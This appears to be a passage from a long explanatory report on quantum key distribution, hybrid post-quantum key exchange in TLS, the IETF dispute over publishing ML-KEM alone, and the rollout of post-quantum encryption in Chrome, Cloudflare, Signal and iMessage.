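Eve could intercept only a fifth of the photons, which would cause 5% errors. Real links have some errors even without her, and Alice and Bob can't tell the difference, so they assume Eve caused every error. They correct the errors, then hash the remaining bits into a shorter key that she knows almost nothing about. In 2000 Shor and John Preskill proved that, for long runs with an error rate e, the secret key can be at least 1 − 2h(e) times as long as the string of kept bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). At 5%, 1,000 kept bits give about 430 secret ones. At 11% the formula leaves nothing, so Alice and Bob abandon the run.

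### What the proof covers

Proofs of this kind hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power if several assumptions are true. Quantum mechanics must be correct, and Alice and Bob must make their choices at random. The attacker must be unable to forge the ordinary messages Alice and Bob use to compare bases. Their devices must match the mathematical model and not, for example, send out extra photons that the proof doesn't allow for.

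The *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, by France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, the Netherlands' NLNCSA and the Swedish National Communications Security Authority, states that a useful security proof has to account for lost photons, imperfect detectors and keys of limited length. In early 2024, these security agencies knew of no practical protocol with a complete proof that met this standard. Some commercial protocols that lacked an adequate proof had turned out to be insecure.

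Supporters answer that physics is still a better foundation than an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard. Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, point out that RSA's inventors recommended 200-digit numbers because they thought factoring one would take billions of years. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number. QKD also protects its keys against "harvest now, decrypt later", because Eve has to attack the photons in transit. She can learn the bases from a recording of the ordinary messages, but not the bits.

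However, QKD delivers only the key. To keep the message secret from any possible computer, Alice would need a one-time pad, which combines every bit of the message with a fresh bit of key. Most links carry data far faster than QKD can produce keys, so real systems usually use the key for AES instead. An attacker can still record the AES traffic and decrypt it later if someone breaks AES. That is a smaller risk than relying on any public-key scheme, but nobody has proved AES secure either.

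### How far the photons get

A typical optical fiber lets about 1% of photons through every 100 km, so only one in a million survives 300 km. A source sending a billion photons a second would deliver about 1,000 a second over that distance, but only one every 3,000 years over 1,000 km. Ordinary networks make up for this loss by copying and amplifying the signal, which is impossible with an unknown quantum state.

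A QKD link over working fiber in Sweden reached 303 km in 2026, up from 163 km, according to Tech Times' *Quantum Key Distribution Spans 303 km Over Live Swedish Fiber* (2026). The link used superconducting detectors, which most commercial systems lack. People interviewed for the DSIT study considered fiber QKD best suited to links of up to about 30 km.

Longer routes need relays. Suppose Alice and a relay share the key 0110, and the relay and Bob share 1011. The relay announces 1101, where each 1 marks a bit that differs between the two keys, and Bob flips those bits in his key to get 0110. An outsider learns nothing about the key from the announcement, but anyone who controls the relay knows the key. China's Beijing–Shanghai line has 32 such stations, and an attacker who controls any one of them along a key's route can learn that key.

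| Link | Year | Distance | Must users trust a relay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish fiber | 2026 | 303 km | no |
| Beijing–Shanghai fiber line | 2017 | about 2,000 km | yes, at 32 stations |
| Micius satellite, entangled photons | 2020 | 1,120 km | no |
| Jinan-1 satellite, China to South Africa | 2025 | 12,900 km | yes, the satellite |

By 2025 China had built a national fiber network of more than 10,000 km around the Beijing–Shanghai line. Its satellites reach farther because the thin upper atmosphere absorbs little light and empty space absorbs none, but clouds block the signal and a low satellite is overhead for only a few minutes. Most QKD satellites also work as relays, which learn the key. Micius avoided this by sending linked pairs of photons to two ground stations. *Quantum Key Distribution in 2026* (Hale, 2026) cites a rate of 0.12 bits per second for this method. At that rate, sending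 a 256-bit AES key would take 36 minutes, and a one-time pad for a one-megabyte file would take two years.

The European Union's program, EuroQCI, aims to join national fiber networks with satellites. The Swedish link tested a design for one of the national networks. Eagle-1, the program's demonstration satellite, missed its planned launch date of 2024.

Few organizations use any of this for real work. The DSIT study identified eight users in Britain and nine elsewhere, though it searched less thoroughly abroad. All were running trials or pilots, typically with sample data or data that wasn't critical to the business.

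Renner and Wolf expect quantum repeaters to replace the relays eventually. A repeater would extend the quantum link without having access to the key, so hacking one would not expose it. Repeaters need a memory that can hold quantum states, and Renner and Wolf acknowledged in 2023 that existing memories did not hold them long enough to outperform a direct fiber. Three years later, the British interviewees still described repeaters as prototypes.

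### Stealing a key without causing errors

The best-known attack on QKD devices exploits Bob's detectors. He has one for 0 and one for 1, and normally a single photon makes one of them click. Eve shines a bright light down the fiber, which blinds the detectors to single photons, so they respond only to pulses above a certain brightness.

Eve then measures each of Alice's photons and sends Bob a bright pulse with the polarization she found. If Bob picks the same basis as Eve, the whole pulse hits one detector and it clicks. If he picks the other basis, the pulse splits between the two detectors and neither half is bright enough to trigger a click. Bob assumes the photon got lost in the fiber, as most do. He records a bit only when his basis matches Eve's, and it is always the bit she measured. When he and Alice keep the bits for which their own bases match, Eve has all of them, and the error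 rate is zero.

In 2010 researchers showed that two commercial systems were vulnerable to this attack. The following year, a team in Singapore and Norway used it to copy an entire key from a working link. The proof was correct for the detectors it described, but Bob's detectors behaved differently.

NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* lists other attacks going back to 2001, including one in which Eve shines light into a device and learns its settings from the reflection. Researchers are still finding new leaks. *QKD Side Channel* (Ivezic, 2026) describes research on chip-based transmitters in which the part that dims the light also gives off a faint glow that could reveal information about the key.

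Renner and Wolf concede that QKD devices are less secure in practice than post-quantum software. Their long-term answer is device-independent QKD, in which Alice and Bob test their equipment by measuring entangled particles. In the standard test, devices following a prearranged plan succeed at most 75% of the time, while devices measuring entangled particles can reach about 85%. A score near 85% shows that nobody, including the manufacturer, could have known all the results in advance. In 2022 a group at Oxford produced about 96,000 key bits this way in eight hours, using two ions two meters apart. The method's security still depends on the devices not secretly transmitting their results.

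### What the agencies advise

The NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the four European agencies all prefer post-quantum cryptography to QKD. The NSA (2020) does not expect to approve QKD for national security systems unless someone overcomes the technology's limitations. The NCSC said in *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025) that it would not support QKD for government or military use, and that other organizations should not rely on it alone. The four European agencies see a place for it only in niche uses.

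One objection to QKD is that it does not authenticate anyone, so Alice and Bob must already share a secret or be able to check each other's signatures. Renner and Wolf reply that every key exchange has this problem, and that a short shared secret is enough. If Alice and Bob use signatures, Eve has to forge one during the exchange, and breaking the signature scheme later would not reveal the key. This is a good reply, since a link that uses ML-DSA signatures would keep its old keys secret even if someone broke ML-DSA in 2040.

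But two sites that can share a secret in advance could also derive AES keys from it, without using QKD. Or they could send a courier with a one-terabyte disk of random bits, which is as much key as a link producing a million bits a second would deliver in three months. The courier needs no special fiber. However, someone could steal the disk, whereas QKD produces keys as the sites need them.

The agencies also object to the special equipment. Renner and Wolf expect it to get cheaper and argue that any flawed hardware is hard to patch. The need for a separate fiber is already weakening. Physics Today's *Robust quantum encryption demonstrated over high-speed internet network* (2026) describes a test in which the key photons shared a line with ordinary internet traffic. But a phone still can't use a fiber link, and a faulty detector may need a technician, whereas a company can fix faulty ML-KEM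 software remotely.

Eve can also stop Alice and Bob from getting a key by disturbing the photons. Renner and Wolf reply that a large quantum network could route around the disturbance. Ordinary networks can already do this, but most QKD systems are single links. Vendors in the DSIT study said some customers consider this sensitivity to disturbance an advantage because it alerts them when someone is tampering with their fiber.

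*Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020), by the Quantum Communications Hub and its partners, calls the choice between QKD and new algorithms a "false dichotomy". The co-signers included Toshiba and ID Quantique, which sell QKD equipment, but the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, partly agrees. Its paper *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* accepts QKD as an extra layer on links between two fixed points, provided that the expense does not weaken defenses against current attacks. Very few of those attacks exploit weak cryptography, so for most organizations the money would be better spent on other defenses.

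Another reason for governments to fund QKD is that some of the technology behind it may help to build quantum networks. Britain wants to have the world's most advanced quantum network by 2035, and the NCSC thinks such networks could be useful for connecting quantum computers and sensors.

### Do the lattice results change the balance?

Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices strengthens the argument for quantum key distribution a little. In 2023 Renner and Wolf warned that someone might discover new quantum algorithms for problems that cryptographers considered hard. This algorithm is an example, though it is useless at the sizes in NIST's standards.

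But organizations can prepare for a better attack more cheaply by combining several schemes in software, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages. FrodoKEM would add about 30 kilobytes to each key exchange, and HQC would add less. QKD would have a clear advantage only if a discovery broke all these schemes, and the lattice results don't make that look likely.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December aren't a reason to choose QKD either, since moving to the post-quantum standards is enough to avoid them. The same weaknesses could even affect some QKD links. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit elliptic curves, an attacker may eventually be able to forge the signatures on a link that uses these curves and impersonate Bob during the exchange. Such a link would need post-quantum signatures too.

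### Who might use both

A company can hash a key from ML-KEM and a key from QKD into one key, so that an attacker needs both. *Moving toward an All-of-the-Above Approach to Quantum Cybersecurity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports combining the two technologies because together they protect against more threats. But security specialists in the DSIT study warned that QKD may add little to a well-designed post-quantum system.

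Combining QKD with ML-KEM is most useful for secrets that must last for decades, because attackers can exploit a flaw in ML-KEM long after the key exchange but generally have to exploit a flaw in QKD while the link is running. For example, an attacker who discovers a detector flaw in 2040 could not use it to get keys from 2026, because the photons no longer exist.

QKD would best suit a user with two guarded sites in the same city, a fiber between them, data that stays sensitive for decades, and money left over after moving everything else to post-quantum cryptography. Two data centers that copy medical or diplomatic archives to each other might qualify. Ten of the 17 users in the DSIT study are in finance, where most transactions need protection only while they are under way, so many of them would gain little from long-term secrecy. Intelligence and defense agencies have more long-lived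 secrets, but the NSA and the NCSC advise them against using QKD.

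## Should the new algorithms be used alone or together with the old ones?

For key exchange, most organizations should use the new and old algorithms together for now. Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange adds 32 bytes in each direction and keeps traffic secret if someone learns to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer. The elliptic-curve exchange doesn't protect against a quantum computer, and it protects less if 256-bit curves are as weak as some outsiders suspect. Since 2025 the engineers who write internet standards have argued over whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM alone, and Bernstein accuses the NSA of packing the vote. The NSA had preferred ML-KEM alone for its own systems, but its December 2026 advisory allows the combination.

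### Two exchanges, one key

*RFC 10024*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, specifies three hybrid key exchanges for TLS 1.3. The usual choice, X25519MLKEM768, runs X25519 and ML-KEM-768 in the same pair of messages. The browser sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte X25519 key. The server uses the ML-KEM key to encrypt a random value and returns the 1,088-byte result with its own 32-byte X25519 key. Each exchange gives both sides a 32-byte secret. Each side then joins the two secrets and hashes the 64 bytes with the messages so far to get the keys that encrypt the connection.

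Suppose the secrets had only four bits each, 0110 from ML-KEM and 1011 from X25519. Both sides would hash 01101011. An attacker who had broken ML-KEM would know the first half but would still have to guess the second from 16 possibilities, and a wrong guess would give an unrelated hash. Real secrets have 2²⁵⁶ possible second halves, so the attacker has to break X25519 as well.

| Key exchange | Bytes from browser | Bytes from server |
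|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 alone | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 | 1,120 |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 (uses P-256) | 1,249 | 1,153 |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 (uses P-384) | 1,665 | 1,665 |

The order of the two secrets matters for organizations that must follow US government rules. NIST allows them to be combined if the first comes from an approved method in certified software. ML-KEM therefore comes first in X25519MLKEM768, while the curve comes first in the other two hybrids. A bank with certified P-256 software can add ML-KEM before its ML-KEM code is certified.

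A hybrid doesn't protect against a bad random-number generator that both exchanges share. In ML-KEM, the server's random value comes straight from its generator, and the client recovers it exactly. If the generator had a back door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a malicious client could use that value to predict the server's next random numbers, including its X25519 secrets. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also warn that the security analysis depends on TLS hashing the whole exchange of messages, so the same hybrid design may be unsafe in another protocol.

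### The case for each side

The argument for hybrids is that ML-KEM is young and could fail suddenly, as SIKE did. The French and German security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, recommend hybrids for this reason, though they accept hash-based signatures without a second algorithm. A hybrid also protects against many mistakes in new ML-KEM code.

The benefit of using X25519 alongside ML-KEM depends on how long the data must stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that someone will find a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer within ten years. X25519 would still protect today's traffic unless a quantum computer arrived in the same period, which experts surveyed in 2025 thought 28–49% likely. If the two events are independent, using both exchanges lowers the risk from 5% to between 1.4% and 2.5%. The benefit is much smaller for data that must stay secret for 50 years,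 because a quantum computer will probably have arrived by then.

The NSA argued against hybrids for national security systems, and Britain's GCHQ made similar arguments. A hybrid needs more code and more combinations to test. Three sizes of ML-KEM and three curves could make nine pairs, and both ends of a connection have to support the same one. Operators would also have to pay for a second migration, because they will want to remove X25519 once a quantum computer can break it.

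These drawbacks are small for a public website. RFC 10024 allows only three of the nine pairs, and a server has to keep its X25519 code anyway for visitors with older browsers. The second migration is also optional, since running a useless X25519 exchange wastes little. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, says X25519 adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of processor time, and calls ML-KEM alone "strictly worse by every measure". That goes too far, because leaving out X25519 avoids the risk of bugs in its code. An agency that buys all its equipment to one specification, and has no older browsers to serve, has a better case for leaving it out.

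### The fight over ML-KEM alone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the specifications for TLS and many other internet protocols. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The group decides by "rough consensus", which has no fixed threshold and is judged by the group's chairs. Before a draft can become an RFC, it has to pass a "last call" for objections in the group, and then the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) has to approve it.

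The main disagreement over the hybrid specification was which of its three hybrids to recommend, and the TLS group had not settled it when the IESG approved the specification. The group later chose X25519MLKEM768, which the public registry of TLS options marks "Recommended: Y". The other two are marked N, which means only that the IETF takes no position on whether they are suitable.

The draft for ML-KEM alone has been much more contentious.

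| Step | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Call to adopt the draft | April 2025 | chairs found rough consensus to adopt |
| First last call | ended December 2025 | no consensus to publish |
| Second last call | February 2026 | not published; 22 to 21 against, by Lee's count |
| Third last call | 24 June – 8 July 2026 | chairs found rough consensus to publish |
| IETF-wide last call | 30 July – 13 August 2026 | went to the IESG for a decision |

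Bernstein has opposed the non-hybrid draft from the start. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025), he told the IESG that the chairs had wrongly declared consensus for adoption and broken procedure. The IESG sided with the chairs in October 2025. He also appealed to the Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against IESG decisions, and it rejected his latest appeal on 30 June 2026.

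In the first last call, the largest group wanted to publish the draft unchanged, but many people wanted changes and a small group opposed publishing it at all. During the second, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection". Another participant replied that nobody has a veto under rough consensus. Kobeissi had also objected to wording that said using ML-KEM alone was necessary for "migrating beyond hybrids". The draft's author, Deirdre Connolly, answered that the current version didn't contain that wording.

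After the February call, Bernstein wrote on his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), that the chairs were like referees who hide the scoreboard and order another game whenever the wrong team wins. The 22 to 21 split showed no consensus either way, so the chairs had grounds to ask for revisions. But repeated calls favor publication, because supporters need to succeed only once. Bernstein argues in *NSA and IETF, part 8* (cr.yp.to, 2026) that publishing by mistake would do more harm than refusing by mistake.

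In *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2026), Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, gave reasons for asking again. The registry now recommended a hybrid, and the group had agreed to forbid reusing a key in more than one TLS connection, which had been a particular worry with ML-KEM. Standards bodies for mobile networks and Wi-Fi wanted a stable document to cite. Salowey also pointed to Kobeissi's computer model of TLS, which supported earlier results that ML-KEM is secure in TLS and that a hybrid stays secure if one part fails. Ivezic (2026) notes in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that using ML-KEM alone gives up the protection described in the second result. Salowey promised that this time the group would drop the draft if there was no consensus.

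Both sides then recruited supporters. Bernstein's campaign page on cr.yp.to (2026) urged readers to join the mailing list and object, and Lee appealed to another list. Six NSA employees supported publication, according to cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). They included Morgan Stern, who had supplied NIST with the disputed sentence about NewHope, and Mike Jenkins, who had never posted to the group before. IETF rules allow all of this, but a participant in the thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* complained that both sides had tried to stack the vote.

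On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. More people had supported the draft than opposed it, and the chairs put support among established participants and recognized experts at "roughly 7/10". Bernstein counted 82 objectors. Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's post-quantum team, asked how the chairs had reached their figure. Salowey replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release any further analysis.

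### Did the NSA get its way?

The NSA had a public reason to want this document. Its rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM without a curve, and a published specification makes compatible products easier to buy. The six messages prove nothing more. They could have decided the result only if it was very close, and nobody outside can check how close it was among the people the chairs counted, because the chairs did not list them.

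Bernstein's complaints about conflicts of interest vary in strength. He reports that one of the two chairs running the calls is an officer of a small consulting firm where one of the six NSA employees also works. That is a good reason for someone else to have judged the consensus. He also describes most of the Internet Architecture Board as employees of defense contractors, but his list includes people from Google, Comcast and Cloudflare, so the label is weak evidence of their loyalties.

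Bernstein claims only that ML-KEM might be weak, as Williams (2025) points out in *NSA up to their old tricks*, so the dispute does not depend on a secret weakness. If ML-KEM is weak, attackers will be able to read everything they have recorded from people who used it alone, whatever the NSA intended.

In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Dukhovni (2026) defends publishing the draft as a stable description for people who choose to use ML-KEM alone. The draft would become an "Informational" RFC with an N in the registry, while the hybrid is on the standards track with a Y. The cryptographer Tanja Lange expects readers to treat any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of its registry entry. She is probably right about many buyers. But TLS already has registered codes for ML-KEM alone, and some software supports them, so refusing to publish the draft would not have stopped anyone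 from using ML-KEM that way. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but faults the chairs for publishing a number they would not explain, which seems fair.

The revised draft explains what the N means and warns about exposing random-number output. Melnikov (2026), a security reviewer, judged it ready on 12 August in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*. In its *Last Call* (2026), the IESG had promised a decision within a few weeks, but it is unclear whether it has since approved the draft.

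### The NSA allows hybrids

In a December advisory, the NSA told operators who need a hybrid to follow RFC 10024. Valsorda thinks the agency relented because it was in a hurry. Software for X25519MLKEM768 is already widely available, so many operators can turn it on now instead of waiting for products that support ML-KEM alone. He adds that the change makes it more believable that the NSA had opposed hybrids for simplicity.

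Haste is the most likely explanation, but the advisory's wording also allows a narrower one. RFC 10024 also covers SecP384r1MLKEM1024, whose two parts are on the NSA's approved lists, unlike X25519 and ML-KEM-768. The agency may have had that hybrid in mind for national security systems. The change is also weak evidence about the agency's earlier motives, because if the NSA now knows how to break X25519, it loses little by letting people add X25519 to ML-KEM.

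### Which partner?

If 256-bit curves are weak, X25519MLKEM768 offers less protection than it appeared to. If the chance of someone breaking X25519 within ten years were 90%, the combined risk in the earlier illustration would be 4.5%, barely below the 5% for ML-KEM alone. Still, breaking X25519 would not make the ML-KEM part any easier to break. The security consultancy Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), accepts that these curves are probably weaker and still advises enabling X25519MLKEM768 at a minimum.

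SecP384r1MLKEM1024 is a better choice for long-lived secrets where both ends support it. It has a larger curve and the strongest version of ML-KEM, and adds 994 bytes to the whole exchange.

Neither X25519 nor P-384 helps against Anthropic's attack on structured lattices, because that attack needs a quantum computer, and any machine able to run it could break either curve with far less effort. A curve can help only if someone finds a better attack on lattices for ordinary computers, such as a practical version of the one Smart described. Guarding against a quantum attack on ML-KEM requires a second scheme that is also post-quantum. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages pairing schemes that rely on different mathematics.

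| Pair | Total bytes, both directions | If an ordinary computer breaks ML-KEM | If a quantum computer breaks ML-KEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 and X25519 | 2,336 | protected if X25519 holds | exposed |
| ML-KEM-1024 and P-384 | 3,330 | protected if P-384 holds | exposed |
| ML-KEM-768 and HQC-1 | about 9,000 | protected if HQC holds | protected if HQC holds |
| ML-KEM-768 and FrodoKEM | over 30,000 | protected if the attack needs structured lattices | protected if the attack needs structured lattices |

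HQC gives the best balance of size and variety, but its standard is unfinished and RFC 10024 does not include it. Pairing two young schemes also means trusting more new code. An organization could keep the curve as a third part, adding 64 bytes, so that a flaw in both new schemes would not immediately expose its traffic. For ordinary browsing, nearly four times as much data in every key exchange is a lot to send for protection against an attack nobody has. The extra data would matter little between two data centers that open a few long connections a day.

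Hybrid signatures are less urgent, because recording traffic now doesn't help a forger later, but they add little overhead where software supports them. Valsorda recommends updating OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, to version 10.6 and switching to keys that combine ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519. Ed25519 adds 64 bytes to the 2,420-byte ML-DSA-44 signature, and an attacker would have to forge both parts to log in.

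## How did browsers and messaging apps adopt post-quantum encryption?

Browsers took about eight years to adopt post-quantum encryption, from Google's first trial in 2016 to default use in Chrome in 2024. The cryptography worked from the start, but its longer messages broke some servers and firewalls. By December 2026, 73% of the connections people made to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key exchange. Signal and Apple had it easier because each writes the app at both ends of a conversation. Most of the signatures that confirm who is at the other end are still not post-quantum, but browsers should start accepting post-quantum website certificates in 2027.

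### Experiments on live traffic, 2016–2019

In July 2016 Google began testing NewHope, a lattice key exchange, alongside X25519 in Chrome, and called the combination CECPQ1. *CECPQ1 results* (ImperialViolet, 2016), a blog post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, reports that connection setup took one millisecond longer at the median, 20 milliseconds longer for the slowest 5% of connections and 150 milliseconds longer for the slowest 1%. Nobody reported a broken connection. Google then ended the test, having said at the outset that it did not want its choice to become a de facto standard (Google, 2016).

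The lack of failures was probably due in part to the use of TLS 1.2, in which the browser's first message only lists the methods it supports and the large keys are sent later. TLS 1.3 saves a round trip by having the browser send a key in its first message, before the server has indicated which method it will accept. Every server therefore receives the post-quantum key in that message, including servers that cannot use it.

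Google padded Chrome's first message with random bytes in 2018 to find out how much message size mattered. ImperialViolet's *Post-quantum confidentiality for TLS* (2018) describes a preliminary check of 2,500 popular sites. With 10,000 extra bytes, roughly what an unstructured lattice scheme needs, 21 sites failed, including LinkedIn and python.org. Google then measured the delay for smaller sizes and estimated it for the largest.

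| Family | Extra bytes | Added delay, median new desktop connection |
|---|---|---|
| Isogenies | 400 | 4.0% |
| Structured lattices | 1,100 | 6.4% |
| Unstructured lattices | 10,000 | 71% (estimate) |

These delays are another reason to prefer structured lattices for web browsing.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare compared a real scheme from each of the two smaller families, again alongside X25519. The lattice scheme, HRSS, had keys of about 1,100 bytes. The other scheme, SIKE, had keys of only 330 bytes but needed far more computation. Google randomly assigned test versions of Chrome to one of the two schemes or to X25519 alone. Kwiatkowski and Valenta's *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment* reports more than 10 million connections over the first 40 days.

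HRSS was faster than SIKE for most connections. SIKE was faster only among the slowest, perhaps because HRSS's longer messages need more packets and are more likely to lose one. On Android, the slowest 1% of connections took at least 4.1 to 4.5 seconds to set up with HRSS, and at least 3.3 to 3.6 with SIKE. In a second phase, each browser switched between methods at random, and HRSS did at least as well as SIKE for 80% of 3,900 clients.

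ImperialViolet's *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (2019) notes that the test left out devices with weaker processors and that people who run test versions of Chrome tend to have worse networks. Both biases favored SIKE, which makes the result against it more convincing. But the experiment measured only speed, not security, and researchers broke SIKE three years later.

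### When the first message needs two packets

An internet packet holds about 1,500 bytes, and a browser's first message used to fit in one. With a lattice key added, the message needs two. Adrian (2023), in *Intent to Experiment*, explains that some servers close the connection when the message is split this way. The message begins with its own length, so a server that has received only the first packet should wait for the rest. These servers instead treat the first packet as the whole message and find it incomplete.

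In 2021, a Google test of lattice-based key exchange exposed bugs in firewalls from Fortinet and possibly Palo Alto Networks. According to Chromium's *CECPQ2*, Google first turned on the exchange only for websites whose domain names began with "aa", then for all those beginning with "a", so that engineers would know the cause if users complained about those sites and no others. Google then switched the feature off again.

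Chrome tried again in 2023 with Kyber, the draft version of ML-KEM, and by November the trial had reached 10% of desktop users. Several companies fixed their products during the trial. In March 2024, *Intent to Ship* (Adrian, 2024) proposed turning Kyber on for all desktop users. Adrian's colleague David Benjamin argued that the trial had long since stopped finding problems and that only a full release would reveal any others.

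Chrome 124 exposed incompatibilities in some network products in April 2024. BornCity's *Chrome 124 breaks TLS handshake* lists affected products from Fortinet, SonicWall, Palo Alto Networks and AWS. Firewalls from Versa Networks dropped the connection if two handshake packets arrived in the wrong order. Versa Networks' *Chrome 124 may break SSL handshake* dates the fix to March 2025. Google kept post-quantum encryption on but let companies disable it temporarily.

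Such faults are rare. Ahmad (2025) found in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* that 0.02% of the servers behind Cloudflare consistently failed on a split message. But a browser that breaks one site in 5,000 will frustrate many people. Cloudflare thinks Chrome could have rolled out post-quantum key exchange five years earlier without these problems. Anyone who recorded web traffic during those years may one day be able to read it.

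Slower connections caused a shorter delay on Android. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* reports that Kyber made connections take 4% longer to set up on desktop, too little to affect how fast pages seemed to load. The effect was noticeable on phones, so Android waited until November 2024. That month Chrome also replaced Kyber with the final ML-KEM. Chrome could not offer both because two post-quantum keys would have made the first message too big, so Google (2024) suggested that servers support both for a while.

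### What the 73% leaves out

*The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) reports that post-quantum key exchange protected nearly 2% of TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare in March 2024. The share of human traffic it protected passed half in October 2025, as Apple began turning it on in its new operating systems. *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (GeekRadar, 2026) gives a figure of 73% for December 2026.

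Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key exchange on its servers for nearly all customers in 2022, so the figure mainly reflects how many people have an up-to-date browser. It excludes bots, and TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) notes that Cloudflare's division between bots and humans shifted in September, which may have slightly changed the share. Websites in general are further behind. In a September 2025 survey of the 100,000 most popular domains, Jan Schaumann found that 39% supported post-quantum key exchange, up from 28% six months earlier.

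The biggest omission is the connection between Cloudflare and the website's own server, called the origin, from which Cloudflare often has to fetch the page. The share of origins that supported post-quantum key exchange rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 3.7% in October 2025 and about 10% in 2026. If support were spread evenly, about 7% of requests that go through Cloudflare to the origin (73% of 10%) would have post-quantum protection all the way. The true share could be quite different, because busy sites may have upgraded sooner. A visitor whose browser reports a post-quantum connection cannot tell whether Cloudflare's connection to the origin is also post-quantum.

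### Signal and iMessage

A messaging app has to set up a conversation while the other person may be offline, then keep it secure for years. Signal added post-quantum encryption to the setup first, with a protocol called PQXDH in September 2023. Bob's phone leaves several public keys on Signal's server in advance. To start a conversation, Alice's phone fetches them, performs several X25519 exchanges, and encrypts a random secret with Bob's Kyber key. It then hashes all the results into the first session key, as in the hybrids that browsers use.

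During a conversation, Signal's "ratchet" keeps replacing the keys. Each reply brings a fresh X25519 key, so a thief who copies the keys from Alice's phone once soon loses access. Even with PQXDH, however, a thief who also had a quantum computer could break each new X25519 key and keep reading.

In October 2025 Signal added a second ratchet, SPQR, which uses ML-KEM-768. An ML-KEM-768 public key is 1,184 bytes, too long to attach to every short text, so the app sends it in pieces. If each message carries 32 bytes, the key takes 37 messages. Some may get lost, so the app also sends spare pieces. For example, to send the numbers 3 and 5, it can use the straight line with height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2. The line continues to 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 4, which serve as spares, and any two of the four points are enough to recover the 3 and 5. An attacker therefore can't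 stop the update by blocking any single piece.

Apple's PQ3, announced for iMessage in February 2024, protected both the initial key exchange and later key updates from launch. It sends a new Kyber key about every 50 messages and at least once a week, so an attacker with copied keys and a quantum computer could read new messages only until the next update.

| Protocol | Start of conversation | Renewal during it | Proof of identity |
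|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, PQXDH (2023) | Kyber-1024 and X25519 | X25519 | elliptic curve |
| Signal with SPQR (2025) | Kyber-1024 and X25519 | ML-KEM-768 and X25519 | elliptic curve |
| Apple, PQ3 (2024) | Kyber-1024 and P-256 | Kyber-768 and P-256 | elliptic curve |

The last column shows the remaining weakness, which is that both apps still rely on elliptic-curve signatures for authentication. In Signal, Bob's long-term identity key signs the Kyber key he leaves on the server. An attacker who could compute his private identity key from the public one could sign a false Kyber key and secretly relay the conversation. Comparing safety numbers, Signal's check against impostors, would not reveal the attack, because the attacker would be using Bob's real identity key. PQ3 uses elliptic-curve signatures to authenticate both keys and messages. As on the web, forging these signatures later would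 not expose old messages. If 256-bit curves are as weak as Valsorda suspects, an attacker might not need a quantum computer to forge the signatures.

### Why website certificates lag

In May 2026, *The road ahead to a fully post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2026) summed up the use of post-quantum certificates on the public web as "nothing". The first obstacle is size. On a first visit, Cloudflare's site sends five signatures and two public keys. Three of the signatures link a trusted root certificate to the connection, and two are receipts from public logs that record every certificate. The signatures and keys take 5 × 64 + 2 × 32 = 384 bytes with elliptic curves, and 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes with the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA-44.

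Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) reports that setup messages above 10 kilobytes break roughly 5% of connections. They would also be a heavy burden on short visits, because Cloudflare found that the median new connection over QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, delivers only 8.1 kilobytes in total.

The second obstacle is that new certificates protect nobody while browsers still accept the old ones. *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap* (Benjamin and DeBlasio, 2026) explains that an attacker with a quantum computer could break the key of any old certificate authority the browser trusts and issue a certificate for any site, even one that had upgraded. Yet a browser that dropped every old authority today could not open most of the web.

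Benjamin and DeBlasio propose moving to post-quantum certificates in stages. A site could first tell browsers to accept only post-quantum certificates for it in future, but that would not protect someone's first visit unless the browser came with a list of such sites. Later, browsers would trust only post-quantum authorities while still letting sites use their old keys. An authority could put its post-quantum signature on a site's existing key and hide it inside an ordinary certificate, so the site's software would not have to change. Sites with old keys would remain vulnerable, but nobody could forge a certificate for a site that had switched to post-quantum keys. Benjamin and DeBlasio expect the last stage, rejecting old keys, to take a "very, very long time".

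### One signature for a million certificates

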